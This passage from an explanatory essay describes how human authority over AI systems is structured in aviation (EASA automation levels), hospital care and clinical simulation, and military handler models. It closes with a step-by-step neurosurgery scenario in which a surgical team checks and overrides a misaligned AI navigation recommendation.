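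Reviewers can also pass on responsibility without noticing. Heil, who works with Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot, often hears people say that an answer is correct because they have compared it with its source. He points out that the source may be out of date, and that there may be nobody responsible for keeping it accurate. For example, if an agent quotes last year's travel policy, a reviewer can confirm every word and still approve the wrong payment.

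### Aviation: authority task by task

Airlines, hospitals and armies limit the authority of AI systems in different ways. EASA, the European aviation regulator, classifies AI systems by how much authority the human keeps. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval.

| Level | What the AI system does | Authority of the human | Example |
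|---|---|---|---|
| 1A: augmentation | Helps to gather and analyse information | Full | It predicts how a situation will develop |
| 1B: assistance | Helps the human choose between options | Full | It suggests a radio frequency, which the pilot accepts or changes |
| 2A: cooperation | Decides and acts, while the human can check every decision and step in | Full | It lands the aircraft, but the pilot can abort the landing |
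| 2B: collaboration | Takes some decisions fairly independently, while the human can still step in | Partial | A "virtual co-pilot" shares the work and can agree changes with the pilot |
| 3A: safeguarded automation | Acts largely alone, and alerts the human when safety requires it | Limited | One operator supervises many drones and can end a drone's flight |
| 3B: non-supervised automation | Acts with no human involved | None | – |

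At level 2A, the system helps the pilot achieve her own goal under a fixed division of tasks. At level 2B, the two share a goal and can change who does what during the flight. In one example, the system controls the speed during a descent while the pilot controls the aircraft's attitude (the angle at which it flies). A task can move from one to the other, but they never both have it at once. Many office teams could use this rule, because a task that belongs to both an employee and an agent may go unwatched.

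A manufacturer must classify a system by the most it can do, and choose the higher level if in doubt. A company therefore cannot describe a virtual co-pilot as an assistant just because it usually only gives advice.

The levels are definitions, so they cannot show whether pilots will use the authority they have. A pilot who has the authority to abort every automatic landing cannot use it effectively if they have stopped paying attention. In a September 2026 conference paper, EASA accepts that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests asking whether the human's role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions. It also says regulators should ask applicants about responsibility under advanced automation. Authority and answerability can be separate, since a level 3B system has no human user in the operation but somebody must still answer for a crash.

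The 2024 paper gives guidance only for levels 1 and 2. In June 2026, EASA proposed a new version that also covers level 3, and took comments on it until 12 August.

### Hospitals: authority through professional judgement

Hospitals rely more on the judgement of individual professionals. In *Unlocking the Full Potential of Health Care Teams* (Hsu, Pokharel and colleagues, 2026), the AI system makes recommendations that clinicians can accept, refine or reject, and the clinicians keep final accountability. Hsu and colleagues want teams to treat a recommendation as the start of a discussion, but warn that automation bias may lead people to follow it mechanically.

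In a study of 39,849 primary care visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi, an AI tool gave clinicians advice in the background. Clinicians who used it made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. This suggests that AI can advise while clinicians decide, even in busy clinics, although it doesn't show that leaving the decision to the clinicians caused the improvement.

Hsu and colleagues also propose that AI could help decide who joins a patient's team. If a patient with pneumonia suddenly develops very low blood pressure, a system could call in an intensive care specialist, and might even pick the one whose past cases went best. This could save time and perhaps lives. But a system that helps choose the doctors would also influence who judges its next recommendation, and people might not notice because each doctor would still be free to disagree with it.

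Clinicians can practise disagreeing with an AI system in a simulation, where a mistake harms no patient. Shaikh and Eppich propose briefing the team on the system's role and known limits, then deliberately exposing the team to an error by the system. Participants would practise overriding it and afterwards discuss how they responded. They would also learn to ask for information that the system holds but has not provided, and to use *closed-loop communication*, in which the listener repeats a message so that the speaker can confirm it.

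These are proposals. The standard instruments for rating teamwork in simulations do not measure how well people override an AI system, so a trainer might praise a team for rejecting a recommendation it should have accepted.

AI can also contribute to the discussion after a simulation. *Artificial intelligence to support debriefing in simulation-based healthcare education*, a review of seven studies, found that AI mainly assisted the human who led the discussion. In *Generative AI in simulation debriefings*, experts valued AI-written reports for recording exchanges they would probably have missed, but keeping the context of these exchanges was still difficult. The division of work described in the review is sensible because software can count how often each person spoke, while the trainer can ask a nurse why she stopped speaking.

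### Military systems: authority through a handler

Wood's proposal for weapons gives authority to a particular person, the handler. The machine may find targets and carry out a strike, but the handler must judge whether its use would be lawful and stop it if not. An officer can order her to use the system for a task, much as he might with a dog team, but she must still make that judgement, and she answers for what the system does.

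To make this fair, Wood would involve her long before the system reaches the battlefield. She would learn what data it trained on, see the mistakes it made and try to trick it into making more. After a mission, she would help the technicians trace faults and have a say in any retraining. He compares this to working with a dog, since someone who just buys a trained dog cannot expect it to obey. By the same reasoning, a company that appoints an agent's owner on the day the software arrives has probably done so too late.

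Wood acknowledges limits to the comparison with dogs. A dog's mistake affects one place, while a fault in networked software can spread to many weapons at once. Soldiers may also grow too attached to a machine whose purpose is partly to take risks for them. Wood cites a soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. He suggests letting handlers train with the software separately from the vehicle that will carry it, so that they still have their partner if they lose the vehicle.

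Wood offers the approach as a sketch, and it has two weaknesses. He wants handlers to view AI systems as collaborators, even though he does not think the systems are agents in the full sense. This might improve cooperation, but it might also make handlers check the systems less, as the "AI employee" label did in some organisations. A handler could also easily become a moral crumple zone if an officer sends her system into conditions where she has never tested it, so she needs to be able to refuse without damaging her career.

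### The operating theatre, turn by turn

Current practice is no longer far from the brain operation that Shaikh and Eppich set in 2030. In August 2026, The National (2026) reported that surgeons at University College London's neurological hospital had removed a brain tumour with live support from an AI system. The system analysed video of the operation and helped the team recognise important anatomy and instruments. Jeffers and Westley (2026) note in *AI-assisted neurosurgery* that the surgeon remained responsible for the procedure.

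The system in Shaikh and Eppich's case also suggests a course of action, but they do not write out the discussion that follows. In one possible version, the patient told her surgeon before the operation that she would accept a lower chance of survival to protect her speech, and the team has now removed most of the tumour.

1. **The AI system recommends.** It reports that a small piece of tumour remains, 6 mm from nerve fibres that the patient needs for speech, and recommends removing it. If the screen instead displayed "Next step: remove remaining tumour", the team could mistake the recommendation for a plan that the surgeon had already approved.
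2. **A nurse objects.** She says that a tray knocked the reference frame ten minutes ago. The system uses this frame to work out where the patient's head is, so its distances may now be wrong. She might have kept quiet if the surgeon had already reached for an instrument, or if nobody had told her at the briefing that she could interrupt.
3. **The surgeon asks for grounds.** The nurse describes what she saw. The system reports that it is relying on that morning's scan and has not checked its alignment since the start of the operation. The surgeon asks what the recommendation depends on, because "Are you sure?" could lead the system to repeat itself confidently or give way at once.
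4. **The surgeon checks.** She touches a probe to a known point on the skull, and the screen shows it 4 mm away from where it should be. The distance to the speech fibres could therefore be as little as 2 mm. If she had asked the system to assess its own alignment and accepted the answer, she would still have been relying on the thing in doubt.
5. **The surgeon decides and states the decision.** She says, "I've decided to leave the last piece. The navigation is out, and she asked us to protect her speech." The anaesthetist repeats that they are leaving it. A mumbled "OK" could have meant that the nurse was right or that the assistant should start cutting. "The system is wrong, so we have to stop" would also have been misleading, because the surgeon could have realigned the system and continued.
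6. **A doctor records it.** The entry gives the system's recommendation, the nurse's objection, the result of the check, and the surgeon's name, decision and reasons. An automatic note such as "Team overrode AI recommendation" would leave out who decided and why.

If the frame had not moved, the distinction between the system's contribution and the surgeon's authority could have been easier to miss. The nurse would have had no reason to object, and the surgeon might have removed the last piece without anyone saying that this was her decision. If the patient had then woken up unable to speak, she would have been just as entitled to an explanation. The surgeon should therefore state and record a decision this important whether or not she agrees with the system.
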